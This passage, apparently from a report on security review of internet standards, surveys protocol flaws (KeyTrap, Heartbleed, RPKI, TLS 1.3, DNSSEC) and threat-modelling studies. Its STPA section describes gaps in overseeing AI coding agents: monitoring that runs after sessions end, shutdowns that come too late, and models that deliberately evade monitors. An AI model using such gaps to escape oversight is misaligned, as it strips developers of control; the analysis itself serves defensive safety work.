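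An attacker can publish many DNSSEC keys with the same tag alongside many signatures that all fail. The resolver has to try every key with every signature, so the work grows as the product of the two numbers. In February 2024 Elias Heftrig, Haya Schulmann, Niklas Vogel and Michael Waidner, at the German research centre ATHENE, disclosed the attack under the name KeyTrap. A single packet could raise the number of processor instructions two-million-fold, and it stalled some resolvers for up to sixteen hours. The team traced the underlying requirements to a DNSSEC specification from 1999.

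The 2005 documents correctly described the general danger but also required resolvers to expose themselves to it. A reviewer who read only the security section would have been reassured to find the threat there. To catch the problem, a reviewer had to go through the mandatory steps one at a time with the warning in mind and ask how much work each could cause. Software makers responded by capping the number of attempts, so a patched resolver no longer follows the original instruction exactly.

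A safety framework can also have a security flaw if a rule that makes sense for one purpose can be exploited for another. A separate risk chapter will not necessarily reveal the flaw.

### Heartbleed: a mistake in the code

The heartbeat extension lets each of two computers on an encrypted connection check that the other is still there. One sends a piece of data and states its length, and the other sends the same data back. Robin Seggelmann, Michael Tuexen and Michael Williams published the specification, RFC 6520, in February 2012. They wrote in its security section that the security considerations for the underlying encryption protocols applied, and added, "This document does not introduce any new security considerations."

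The specification for the TLS heartbeat extension, RFC 6520, requires the receiver to silently discard a message if its stated length is too large. The programmers of OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on, omitted this check. A client could send a few bytes, claim to have sent many more, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent server memory, including passwords and private keys. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and the bug, known as Heartbleed, became public in April 2014. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of popular websites using encryption had been vulnerable.

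Seggelmann wrote the OpenSSL code and helped write the specification, so he knew the rule. He forgot to include the check, and the colleague who reviewed his code did not notice it was missing. A longer security section would probably have changed little. Testing with malformed messages would have been more useful, as would a code review that looked specifically for missing length checks.

The designers arguably share some of the responsibility. The heartbeat message let the sender choose how much data to include, which a simple test of whether the other side is there doesn't require. A threat analysis that asked what could go wrong if an implementer made a common mistake might have led them to require a fixed length. They did have a reason to allow variable sizes, which help a sender discover how large a packet the network can carry.

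Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues (2016) make a similar argument in *SoK* about the people who install and run software. They surveyed common protocols and objected to blaming every insecure setup on human error, since the design often makes mistakes easy. One of their examples is TFTP, a very simple file transfer protocol with no way to check who is connecting. Operators have to shield TFTP servers from the open internet, and an earlier study had found more than 600,000 that anyone could reach.

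### Predictable identifiers: the same mistake for decades

Protocols generate numbers to tell one connection, packet or query from another. An outsider who can guess the next number can often forge a message that the receiver will accept. *Unfortunate History of Transient Numeric Identifiers* (RFC 9414, July 2023), by Fernando Gont and Iván Arce, documents how often designers and programmers have got this wrong.

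A well-known example is the initial sequence number in TCP, from which each side starts counting the data it sends. The 1981 specification suggested taking this number from a counter that advances steadily with time. In 1985 Robert Morris showed that an attacker could predict the number and impersonate a trusted machine. Steven Bellovin wrote about the weakness in 1989. An intruder exploited the weakness to break into a security researcher's computers in December 1994, and in 1996 Bellovin published a method for making the numbers hard to guess. The Internet Engineering Task Force did not adopt that method as a proposed standard until 2012. Meanwhile, similar weaknesses appeared elsewhere, such as in the numbers that identify fragments of a packet.

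The knowledge was freely available for most of this time, but each group of authors analysed its own protocol and copied a convenient way of generating numbers without asking what an outsider could do with a predictable one. In a second document, RFC 9415, Gont and Arce propose first deciding what a number is for (whether it must be unique, for instance, or must also increase) and then choosing a way of generating it that reveals no more than necessary. Their third, RFC 9416, is the narrow addition to the IETF's security guide, and it requires any specification that uses such numbers to state those requirements, analyse the security and privacy consequences, and recommend a way to generate the numbers.

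This pattern is the strongest support for a structured analysis with fixed questions, because one line on a checklist would have raised the issue every time. But a checklist only works on new specifications, and the old code remains. In *Uncovering Gaps Between RFC Updates and TCP/IP Implementations*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025) used language models to compare eight RFCs with seven operating system versions, including Linux, Android and three relatives of Unix. They found fifteen places where the code did not match the standard, including how it generated initial sequence numbers, forty years after Morris. The tool's reported accuracy is 91 percent.

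### Counting flaws in the RPKI standards

This section includes only protocols in which something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often threat analysis fails. If an author found an attack while writing the security section and changed the design to prevent it, there is usually no record of that. Fiebig and colleagues date an early version of the rule to 1992. Protocols from before the rule can't serve as a control group, because their designers expected a small and friendly network, and the protocols would have differed from later ones even if the rule had existed.

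In May 2026, Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues presented *The Fault in Our Drafts*, a systematic study of what share of the known flaws in one group of protocols goes back to the text of the standards. The researchers belong to the centre that found KeyTrap, and three of them worked on both projects.

Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach, but nothing in that exchange proves that the claim is true, so a network can divert traffic by announcing addresses that belong to someone else. Under the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network that may announce that block. Programs called validators collect and check these statements, then pass the results to routers. About fifty RFCs define the system, and more than half of the internet's address blocks are now certified under it.

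Earlier researchers mostly treated RPKI bugs as programmers' errors. Jacobsen and colleagues worked backwards from the bugs to see whether the text of the RFCs had caused them. They collected known problems from academic papers, the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities and reports in the validators' GitHub repositories. To find new ones, they fuzzed the three most popular validators, feeding them about 20 million slightly altered test objects and noting where the programs disagreed. They also used a crawler to download more than 400,000 files from the live system. After grouping reports with the same cause, they traced each issue by hand to the relevant RFC passages or concluded that the RFCs had not caused it.

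| Where the issues came from | Distinct issues | Related to the RFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 35 | 23 |
| CVE entries | 32 | 12 |
| GitHub reports | 49 | 23 |
| Fuzzing | 61 | 23 |
| Crawling | 3 | 3 |

Some issues appear in more than one row. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute 24 of 52 previously known vulnerabilities (46 percent) and 23 of the 61 inconsistencies that fuzzing revealed (38 percent) to flaws in the RFCs. The other 38 inconsistencies arose because a validator ignored a clear requirement.

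The figures for CVEs conflict. The authors attribute 7 of the 32 to flawed requirements in their introduction, but count 12 as related to the RFCs in their table. "Related" may be a looser test than "caused", but they don't explain the difference, so the share is between 22 and 38 percent. They also don't show how they arrived at 52 known vulnerabilities. The first three rows contain 116 issues, including overlaps, and 58 of them are related to the RFCs. That is 50 percent, which is still close to the 46 percent in their headline result.

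These numbers stem from twelve problems in the text, eight of them new. Some passages contradict each other or leave a case undefined. One standard forbids extra "fields" in a certificate without defining the word. The developers of one validator thought it included an organisation's name, and their program stopped treating more than 6,000 of Amazon's address blocks as protected. Another requirement proved unworkable. Validators are supposed to keep downloading from a server even if its security certificate is faulty, since RPKI's own signatures protect the data. None of the three validators does this, and an older one that did was assigned a CVE for it.

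A list of attackers and attacks would not cover most of these problems. An author could carefully discuss eavesdropping, replay and the other attacks and still leave a word undefined. One of the twelve does concern a threat that the standards describe, in which a hostile server creates an endless chain of further servers and stalls every validator that follows it. The standards propose a maximum length for the chain but don't suggest a number. The three validators stop after 11, 30 and 31 steps, but none of them limits how many servers can branch off at a single step, so an attacker can still stall them by creating many branches instead of one long chain.

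The study probably overstates how much harm the texts have done. Jacobsen and colleagues count any disagreement between validators as a security weakness, even if nobody has shown a way to exploit it. That is reasonable for a system meant to give everyone the same answer, but it raises the total. When they ran the validators on live data in January 2025, lasting disagreements affected fewer than twenty entries, and Amazon's problem had already been fixed. The conference's reviewers also asked whether some differences were legitimate choices by developers rather than flaws in the standard. Because the researchers started from failures, they can't say how often a vague sentence does no damage.

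The researchers found two new vulnerabilities that resembled Heartbleed, each of which could crash a validator. One came from a missing check on an empty list and the other from text that a program could not decode. Such bugs can persist even after they are published. *SoK: An Introspective Analysis of RPKI Security*, an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, found that 56 percent of the validators in use had at least one already documented vulnerability.

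The lesson from RPKI for AI safety frameworks is mostly about wording. If a framework promises stronger protection once a model can "meaningfully" help a novice build a weapon, two careful readers could disagree about when that threshold has been met. A reviewer could test for this by giving two people the framework and the same evaluation results, then checking whether they reach the same decision.

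### Attackers improve after publication

A threat analysis that was accurate when written can also become outdated. In 2006 Fenton rated cryptographic weaknesses in DKIM's signatures as high in impact and low in likelihood. He noted that mathematicians had recently made great progress against SHA-1, which the signatures relied on, and expected more. He also warned that mail systems would be slow to change algorithms, because a sender can't tell which ones the recipient supports. Researchers produced the first practical break of SHA-1 in 2017, and the IETF banned it from DKIM the following year.

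Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms.

Fenton could name SHA-1 in advance because its decline was already visible. The usual precaution against an undiscovered weakness is to make the algorithm replaceable. Gondwana and colleagues plan for a DKIM2 message to carry two signatures made with different algorithms, so that mail systems can abandon a broken algorithm in stages. A recipient that can check both signatures will reject the message unless both are valid.

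## Formal analysis before release

Most of the flaws described so far were found after the protocols were already in use. Formal analysis is a way to look for them earlier, and it covers every possible run of a protocol, including runs that nobody would think to test. The IETF's rule on security sections doesn't require it, but one IETF working group began inviting formal analysis of its drafts in 2014.

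### A toy exchange

Suppose Alice wants to know whether Bob's computer is switched on, and she and Bob share a secret key. Alice picks a random number that she has never used before and sends it to Bob. Bob calculates a code from the number and the key and sends the code back. Alice does the same calculation and accepts the reply if the codes match.

The analyst first specifies what the attacker can do. Analysts usually assume an attacker who controls the network, much like the one in Rescorla and Korver's guide, but who can't calculate a code without the key. They call this a Dolev-Yao attacker, after the two computer scientists who described it in the early 1980s.

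Next, the analyst states the property. "Alice can tell whether Bob is there" is too vague to check. A version that a computer can check is that whenever Alice accepts a reply to the number N, Bob calculated a code for N at some earlier moment:

Accept(Alice, Bob, N) at time t ⇒ Reply(Bob, N) at some time u < t

The last step is to search for a run that breaks the property, and here there is one. Suppose Bob sometimes checks on Alice too, with the same key. Alice sends N. The attacker blocks the message and sends N back to her, as if Bob were checking on her. Alice calculates the code and replies. The attacker sends her own code back to her, and she accepts it even though Bob's computer has been off the whole time.

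The designer repairs the exchange by including the replier's name in the code. Alice now accepts only a code made from the key, N and "Bob". Only Alice and Bob have the key, and Alice never makes a code with Bob's name in it, so Bob must have made the code she accepts. He must have made it after she sent N, because N was new. This argument is a proof that covers every possible run against this attacker.

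An analyst who assumed that Alice only asks and Bob only answers would have proved the original version secure. The proof would be correct, but it would no longer apply once Bob checked on Alice.

Real protocols have far too many runs to search by hand, so analysts use programs such as Tamarin and ProVerif. These programs usually treat the cryptography as perfect and look for mistakes in how the protocol uses it. They may return a proof or an attack, or run for days and return neither.

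### TLS before and after the change

TLS is the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. Van der Merwe's *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (2018), which draws on a 2016 paper with Kenneth Paterson, compares how the IETF developed successive versions. The IETF released versions up to TLS 1.2 (2008) and patched them after attacks were found, but for TLS 1.3 it fixed the design in response to attacks found before release.

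Three attacks illustrate the older pattern. In 2009 Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa found that an attacker could open a connection to a server, send the first part of a request, and then pass a victim's connection through as if it were the rest. The server joined the attacker's text to the victim's and treated them as one request. The IETF published a fix in February 2010.

In the BEAST attack of 2011, an attacker who could make a browser send chosen text could test guesses about a secret cookie. The IETF had fixed this weakness five years earlier in TLS 1.1, but most browsers and websites still used TLS 1.0. The CRIME attack of 2012 relied on compression, since the compressed message was slightly shorter when the attacker's guess matched part of the secret. A cryptographer had described that kind of leak in 2002.

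The working group started on TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014 and asked researchers to attack the drafts. In February 2016 it held a workshop in San Diego called "TLS 1.3 Ready or Not". Salz (2024) recalls in *A "permanent" Design Group for TLS* that several teams presented analyses there, made with Tamarin, ProVerif or pen and paper.

One of these efforts caught a serious flaw. Van der Merwe and three colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, and its main properties held. They then added a feature the group was planning, which would let a server ask a client to prove its identity after the connection was open, and found an attack. A client connects to a malicious server and later resumes the connection. Meanwhile, the malicious server opens its own connection to an honest server, passes the honest server's request for proof to the client, and forwards the client's signature back. The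 honest server then accepts the malicious server as the client, because the signature doesn't cover enough to show which connection it was made for. The group changed what the client signs, and the flaw never reached the published standard.

*It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes a later analysis of draft 21 of TLS 1.3 that found a further weakness in authentication, and says this work strongly influenced the final text. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, after 28 drafts.

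Formal analysis doesn't explain the whole difference between TLS 1.3 and earlier versions. The designers also removed compression, renegotiation and several weak ciphers, which they had learned to do from attacks on deployed systems, not from proofs. Attackers have had ten more years to study TLS 1.2. The impersonation attack is better evidence than the overall comparison, because researchers found a specific flaw in a planned feature before anyone depended on it.

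### The Formal Analysis Triage Team

Once TLS 1.3 was out, researchers had less reason to study each new extension, although any extension could invalidate what they had proved. The problem became pressing in January 2024, when the working group held a last call (the final round of comments before a document goes to the IESG) on a draft called RFC 8773bis. The draft lets two computers combine ordinary certificates with a secret key agreed in advance, mainly so that a future quantum computer could not decrypt recorded traffic. Russ Housley, who had refused to support DKIM without a threat analysis when he was a security director in 2005, wrote the draft.

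Most participants supported the draft, but several objected that nobody had formally analysed the change. The group had no policy on which changes needed analysis or what would count as an analysis. Connolly (2024), one of the group's three chairs, wrote in *Proposal* that the draft was in effect blocked. Connolly suggested that a rotating panel of volunteer experts judge whether a proposed change needed a new analysis and how much work that would involve. Connolly pointed out that a small change might require an entirely new security model, while a large one might fit the existing proofs.

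The panel became the Formal Analysis Triage Team, or FATT, with six or seven members. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2024-tls-02* (2024), the chairs consult it after the working group has adopted a draft, so its opinion doesn't affect adoption. Its first review should take a few weeks. The chairs' slides, the IETF's *TLS FATT*, list three possible answers: the draft needs nothing, somebody can update an existing pen-and-paper proof, or somebody ought to build a model with a particular tool. Before the last call, the team considers whether any analysis it asked for is sufficient, and the working group weighs that view when deciding whether to go ahead.

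The team has no veto because, under IETF procedures, a design team advises and the working group decides by rough consensus. Salz wrote in his proposal for such a team that if it recommends an analysis and nobody volunteers to do one, or the working group disagrees, the draft proceeds as usual. A hard gate could also stop a draft just because a handful of volunteers were busy.

The members' names are public, but their deliberations are private so that they can speak freely, according to the minutes. Salz adds, as anecdotal background, that some of the cryptographers the group most needed saw its daily business as a distraction from their real work and found the tone hostile. Privacy still caused trouble in August 2024, when Salz demanded during an argument over RFC 8773bis that the chairs post all of the panel's feedback to the mailing list. The reply, *Re: Consensus call for RFC8773bis Formal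 Analysis Requirement* (Connolly, 2024), was that the chairs had posted all of it in May.

The first case was Housley's draft, which had led to the creation of the team. In October 2024 Housley told the group that the panel's members disagreed about the draft, and the chairs decided to find a member to act as its liaison. *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (Sardar, 2026) reports that the draft eventually got through with a small change and no formal analysis, after Housley had supplied everything the reviewers asked for, so clear written answers were enough in this case.

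### Disputes over the review

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, analyses TLS extensions. His draft gives one participant's view and is partly a list of grievances. He acknowledges that authors very likely have their own.

He wants safeguards to stop other working groups, which can also write TLS extensions, from bypassing the team. He objects that authors are allowed to speak to the team directly while analysts are not, and that messages relayed through the chairs lose their meaning. In one case, he writes, "Tamarin-like" became "Tamarin". A draft on password-based connections seemed ready for its last call in March 2026, but by May the chairs had not announced a contact person from the team. Authors can be slow too, and Sardar warns that an analyst may give up on a draft if questions go unanswered for months. Much of this happens because few researchers know formal methods,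 fewer of them know TLS well, and the tools are hard to learn.

The most bitter dispute was about ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers. A draft would let TLS use ML-KEM alone, but critics preferred a hybrid of ML-KEM and the older elliptic-curve method. Sardar counted about 25 objectors during one last-call period. He asked the chairs to start a FATT review. In June 2026, in *Re: FATT Chance* (Sardar, 2026), he complained that he had to resort to writing a separate draft just to argue that a review would help.

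By then Nadim Kobeissi had done a formal analysis himself. Another participant, John Mattsson, summarised its results: ML-KEM in TLS is secure in the standard symbolic model, and the hybrid is secure unless both components are broken. Mattsson also pointed out that the relevant attacker is assumed to have a quantum computer that breaks the elliptic-curve component, so the hybrid then depends on ML-KEM just as the non-hybrid version does. Sardar replied that people dispute whether a quantum computer would break every elliptic-curve key, and said he preferred the hybrid because of the result about it.

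The participants in that exchange disagreed about which attacker to assume and how likely someone is to break each method. A proof of this kind can't establish that likelihood, and nobody challenged the proof itself. Kobeissi's analysis narrowed the argument to those two questions, and Sardar hoped it would end months of appeals and circular discussion.

Sardar mainly proposes that anyone drafting a substantial TLS extension should write a threat model and informal security goals in the Security Considerations section, and add a diagram of the protocol. One goal might be that the server's identity is assured unless key Y or key Z leaks. If a draft doesn't state its goals, he writes, "it is safe to assume that the goals are still unclear to the authors". He would even count an ambiguity in these texts as an attack.

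Rescorla and Korver told authors in 2003 to say which attacks were in and out of scope, but an analyst was still asking for a usable threat model in 2026. This suggests that many security sections satisfy the rule without giving a verifier anything definite to check. This vagueness also makes more work for analysts. Basin and colleagues describe a formal analysis of how 5G phones and networks agree on keys, which found several flaws, including one that could have charged one customer for another's usage. The analysts spent most of their effort, several person-months, understanding the specification, and then built the model fairly quickly.

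Sardar and his co-authors found vulnerabilities in a draft extension that built remote attestation into the opening exchange of a TLS connection. In remote attestation, a computer proves what software it is running. The finding led the IETF to set up a separate working group on the problem. The draft was not yet a standard, but the vulnerabilities already affected a software product, and its maker published a security advisory.

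### Attacks outside the proofs

In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published Selfie, which is the toy attack applied to a real protocol, TLS 1.3. Two devices can set up a TLS connection using a key they agreed on in advance instead of certificates. If each device sometimes acts as the client and sometimes as the server, an attacker can send Alice's opening message back to her. Her own server software answers, and she forms a secure connection to herself while believing she has reached Bob. If she then sends a command to delete a file on Bob's device, it deletes the file on hers.

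Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL. Ordinary web browsing was not at risk, because it relies on certificates. The proofs applied only if each key belonged to one client and one server that never swapped roles, but the standard contained no instruction to use keys that way. The IETF published guidance with that instruction in 2022.

DNSSEC is a similar case. In *A Security Evaluation of DNSSEC with NSEC3*, Bau and Mitchell (2010) used a program that works through every state of a simplified model. They found several weaknesses, including an option that let an attacker insert a forged name into a signed domain, which they exploited in a laboratory to steal browser cookies. After they added their repairs to the model, the program found nothing more that an attacker could exploit. They noted that this result held within their threat model, which assumed that signatures were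 sound.

The downgrade attacks became public twelve years later, first in *SERVFAIL* (2022) and then more fully in *Downgrading DNSSEC* (Heftrig, Shulman and Waidner, 2023). A resolver that doesn't support a domain's signature algorithm treats the domain as unsigned, so that domains can adopt new algorithms without cutting off older resolvers. An attacker who changed the algorithm number in a reply could make some resolvers skip the signature check and accept forged data. The share of vulnerable resolvers fell to about 5 percent in 2022, after the researchers had warned the operators. Bau and Mitchell's program had no realistic chance of finding these attacks, because it modeled signatures as sound and so left out what happens when a resolver can't check them.

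*Mind the Gap* (Zhang, Bertino and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) looked for flaws that arise between documents. It modelled parts of ten DNSSEC specifications and checked 23 properties, of which 17 held and 6 failed. Three of the failures were new, and three were known attacks, including the downgrade, which ProVerif found in under a second once the model allowed for it.

The worst of the new ones involves wildcards, which are records that apply to any names in a domain that don't have their own records. Each signature includes a count of the parts in the original name, which a resolver uses to work out which wildcard the signature covers. The 2005 specifications set a maximum for the count but no minimum, so the owner of attacker.test can sign a record with a count of one, which the resolver treats as a wildcard for everything under .test. The signature is valid because the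 attacker made it with a genuine key. A separate 2017 specification allows resolvers to reuse stored wildcards to answer later questions, so a vulnerable resolver could give out the attacker's address for some other names under .test and mark the answer as authenticated.

All four of the resolver programs that use this kind of storage lacked the check, although Unbound blocked the basic attack at a later step. Their makers have released fixes. Practical exposure was limited because the attack can overwrite only some existing names, and in September 2026 only 51 of the 1,438 top-level domains met the parent-side conditions it needs. In an earlier scan, about 6 percent of the resolvers that checked signatures were reusing records in the relevant way.

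ProVerif also found this violation in less than a second, but the work before that was slow. Zhang and colleagues went through 41 RFCs, extracted 406 paragraphs in which a requirement touched on validation or stored data, and tagged by hand the ones that constrained another document. This gave them about fifty interactions, and they fully analysed ten. They concede that their published materials don't include the program's original logs, so outsiders can't fully confirm that the attack came from the model rather than the researchers' own reading.

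They list the limits of their model. It doesn't cover attacks that exhaust a resolver with heavy calculations, so it could not have revealed KeyTrap. In the model, names stay secret in domains that publish only scrambled versions of them, but this is because the modeled attacker cannot guess. A real attacker can scramble a list of likely names and look for matches. A symbolic proof also doesn't protect against a break in the cryptography itself, such as the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

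A claim of proof can also be wrong. The designers of Chord, a well-known system for storing data across many computers, advertised its "provable correctness". Basin and colleagues report that a researcher later checked a simple model of Chord by computer and found that none of its seven claimed invariants (conditions that should always be true) held.

Formal analysis found real flaws in TLS 1.3's drafts, 5G and DNSSEC that engineers had missed in ordinary review. It is reasonable to expect it to find more wherever designers can say exactly what must never happen, but that is much harder to say for an AI model than for a protocol. Still, RFC 8773bis passed review on its written answers alone, and the 5G analysts spent most of their time working out what the specification meant. A rule requiring authors to state the attacker, the goals and the assumptions would bring part of the benefit with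 far less work, even if nobody attempted a proof.

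## Experiments and field studies on whether structured analysis finds more threats

A rule can make authors state their assumptions without telling them how to search for attacks. Several methods break that search into fixed questions, and researchers have tested them with students, engineers and a city government's security staff. Most of the experiments compare how much people find and miss with different structured methods, so they give little idea of how the same people would have done without a structured method.

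### STRIDE

An analyst using Microsoft's STRIDE method starts by drawing a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and outside devices that use a system, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and arrows for how it moves between them. STRIDE stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have).

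For a burglar alarm with a motion sensor, a hub and a phone app for the owner, the analyst goes through a drawing of the system one item at a time, using a table that lists which threats apply to each type of item. Three apply to the radio link between the sensor and the hub: someone could alter a reading on the way, listen in to learn when the house is empty, or jam the signal. The hub is a program, so all six types of threat in the table apply. One is that a guest with permission to view the readings could also turn the alarm off. The analyst then crosses out any threat that the stated assumptions exclude. For example, if the sensor is wired to the hub inside a wall, radio jamming no longer matters.

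Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, measured how well beginners apply the technique. Over two years, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed an online newspaper system that had no security controls yet. They had a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish the work at home. On average, 81 percent of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), but the team found only 36 percent of the threats it should have found (recall). Finding each correct threat took about half an hour, not counting the write-up.

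One team found 53 of 55 threats, while another found 8 of 60. The most thorough team also reported the most false threats, and teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. A questionnaire suggested that the students did not realise how much they had missed. This is a serious problem for a mandate, because an author can believe that an incomplete analysis is complete, and a reviewer who sees mostly correct entries may agree.

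The researchers also counted a threat as correct only if it clearly matched an entry in STRIDE's own catalogue of example threats. The 36 percent therefore measures how fully the students used the catalogue. A team that thought of a new attack, as the people who found the OAuth mix-up did, would have earned no credit for it unless the catalogue covered it.

The study had no comparison group working without STRIDE, but in a third year 16 more students wrote security requirements before and after using it. Before using STRIDE, every team neglected authentication, although the assignment asked for it. Afterwards, the teams considered guessable passwords, login sessions that never expire, and fake sites that trick customers. This is the closest the study comes to showing that structure helps, but the researchers call these observations preliminary, and the students also knew the system better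 by the second attempt.

Tuma and Scandariato compared two versions of STRIDE in a controlled experiment (*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, 2018). They divided 110 master's students into 27 teams and gave them four hours to analyse a home monitoring system. Some teams examined each item in the system diagram separately, and the others examined pairs of items that exchange data.

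| System and method | Teams | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online newspaper, no security controls | 10 | 81% | 36% |
| Online newspaper, with login and access controls | 4 | 76% | 31% |
| Home monitoring, item by item | 14 | 60% | 62% |
| Home monitoring, pair by pair | 13 | 60% | 49% |

The difference in recall between the last two rows is statistically significant. Comparisons with the first two rows are less reliable because the teams used different versions of STRIDE and the researchers built the answer keys differently. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) was designed to measure only precision and correct threats per hour, so the difference in recall remains unconfirmed.

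About 30 percent of the threats in the home monitoring reports were duplicates. One common cause was that teams invented threats to fill every box in STRIDE's table. Graded students have a reason to do that, and so would a company that has to satisfy a regulator.

In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues studied 15 professionals at two automotive companies. At each company, two teams analysed the same system, one with STRIDE and the other with eSTRIDE, a variant that adds an analysis of the assets worth protecting and follows whole scenarios. Both methods produced the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. Counting threats alone would have missed this difference, though with only four teams, some of it could be chance.

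Structured analysis also does not guarantee that people write down their assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) report in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* that analysts in practice leave their assumptions implicit. Most of the teams in the home monitoring experiment recorded few or no assumptions.

### STPA and FMEA

STRIDE is a method for identifying threats from attackers. Engineers have long used another method, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), to find harms that don't involve a hostile user. FMEA starts with the parts of a system and works up to the whole. For a train door, the analyst would list the sensor, the motor and the controller, ask how each could fail, and trace the effect on the whole train. The analyst then usually scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to set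 priorities.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works downwards from the harm. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as an injured passenger, and then draws who or what controls what. For each command, the analyst asks four questions. With the command to open the doors, they are:

- Could harm follow if the controller does not send it, for instance during a fire?
- Could harm follow if it does send it, because the train is moving?
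- Could it send the command too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Could it stop too soon, leaving the doors half open, or go on too long?

The last step is to ask what could cause each unsafe command. Suppose the controller opens the doors whenever a sensor detects that the train is at a platform, and an express passes through the station without stopping. The doors open on a moving train, even though the sensor is correct and the software works as written. An analyst who only asks how each part might break could easily miss this.

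*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The researchers had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. These beginners identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA but took longer. The researchers defined effectiveness as the number of different requirements, so a method that produced many trivial ones would also have scored well.

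By contrast, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found that the two methods gave similar results in a case study of a car's collision avoidance system. The study applied FMEA to the system and compared the results with a 2014 STPA analysis that Sulaman had led. The results may be similar partly because some of the same people did both analyses. STPA therefore plausibly has an advantage where harm comes from parts that interact badly, as with the express train, but these studies don't establish that it is better in general.

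### STPA applied to AI developers

Google has tried using STPA to improve the reliability of its own services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that catching these at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Direct claims about avoided harm are rare in this literature, but this one is Google's own judgement in hindsight. Mylius also applied STPA to an AI agent working inside a company and found human and organisational causes of harm, such as commercial pressure that delays a shutdown.

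*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed application of STPA to this risk. It uses public documents to reconstruct a generic AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code, and assumes that the company already has monitoring, human review and restricted access. The analysis found a case in which the safety team orders a shutdown after the agent has already done damage. This can happen even if nothing breaks, because the warning may sit in a queue or the company's procedure for deciding may take too long.

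They also used two related methods. With the first, which checks a planned organisation for missing responsibilities, they found that the public documents name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. The second examines how ordinary work wears down safeguards. For example, monitoring takes place after a session ends, so the agent's code may already be in use when the monitor's risk score arrives. A new model may also start work while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.

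These are more specific than a general warning about loss of control, and a company could check each of them. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occurs at a real developer, and they declined to rank them without operating data. They also say that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly produce a different list. That weakens the argument that structured analysis gives repeatable results, although a written method at least lets a reviewer see where two analysts differed.

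The methods also fit some AI risks poorly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers only a simple control system in operation, and does not yet fully address groups of AI agents or systems that modify their own training. The method for studying everyday wear assumes everyone is trying to do the job well, so it doesn't suit a model that deliberately evades its monitors.

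Language models can already draft parts of such an analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose how each unsafe command could arise and a second instance sort the proposals into groups. They warned that a model's suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider and do not guarantee a complete list. Reviewers can reject a bad suggestion much more easily than they can notice a missing one, and the STRIDE experiments indicate that people already missed many threats when working without a model. A fair test would have two groups of experts analyze the same system, one with a model's draft and one without, and count the threats each group missed.

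### New York City Cyber Command

Only a field study can show whether people act on the results of a threat analysis. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) introduced threat modelling to the organisation that defends New York City's government from cyberattacks. Twenty-five of its 67 employees completed the study. Most were technicians, and the group had almost 15 years' experience on average, but none had applied a threat modelling method before.

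The participants learned a method called Center of Gravity, adapted from military planning. Each person identified the asset their work most depended on, listed what it needed and how it could fail, and worked out who or what could exploit those weaknesses. They then wrote a defence plan. After an hour of teaching, the exercise took 37 minutes on average.

The plans contained 147 proposed defences. Stevens and colleagues describe 64 percent as new in their introduction, but their detailed results show that 33 percent were new and 31 percent were improvements to existing measures. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would probably address the threats, though only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

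After 30 days, 21 participants said they had put at least one of their defences into practice, and 20 said they used ideas from the method in their daily work. After 120 days, the organisation had introduced eight kinds of new protection. It installed 1,331 sensors on previously unmonitored computers, and these detected 541 intrusion attempts. A second login step stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. Outside researchers, invited to test a public web server for 24 hours, found three previously unknown vulnerabilities.

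These are the best results in this literature because they go beyond listing threats and show that defences worked against real attackers. It is less clear whether the analysis caused them, since there was no comparison group and the participants were volunteers whose leaders supported the project. Sensors and a second login step would have worked just as well if a manager had bought them without any analysis. It is also unknown how many of the 541 attempts would have done damage.

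Stevens and colleagues point out that many of the defences were standard advice. The organisation had not adopted them, even though it already followed federal, state and local security rules. One participant remarked that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment". Staff apparently acted only after spending an hour or two thinking about their own systems. This supports threat analysis, but it is also a reason for caution about mandates, since the existing requirements had left obvious gaps.

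### Medical devices and vehicles

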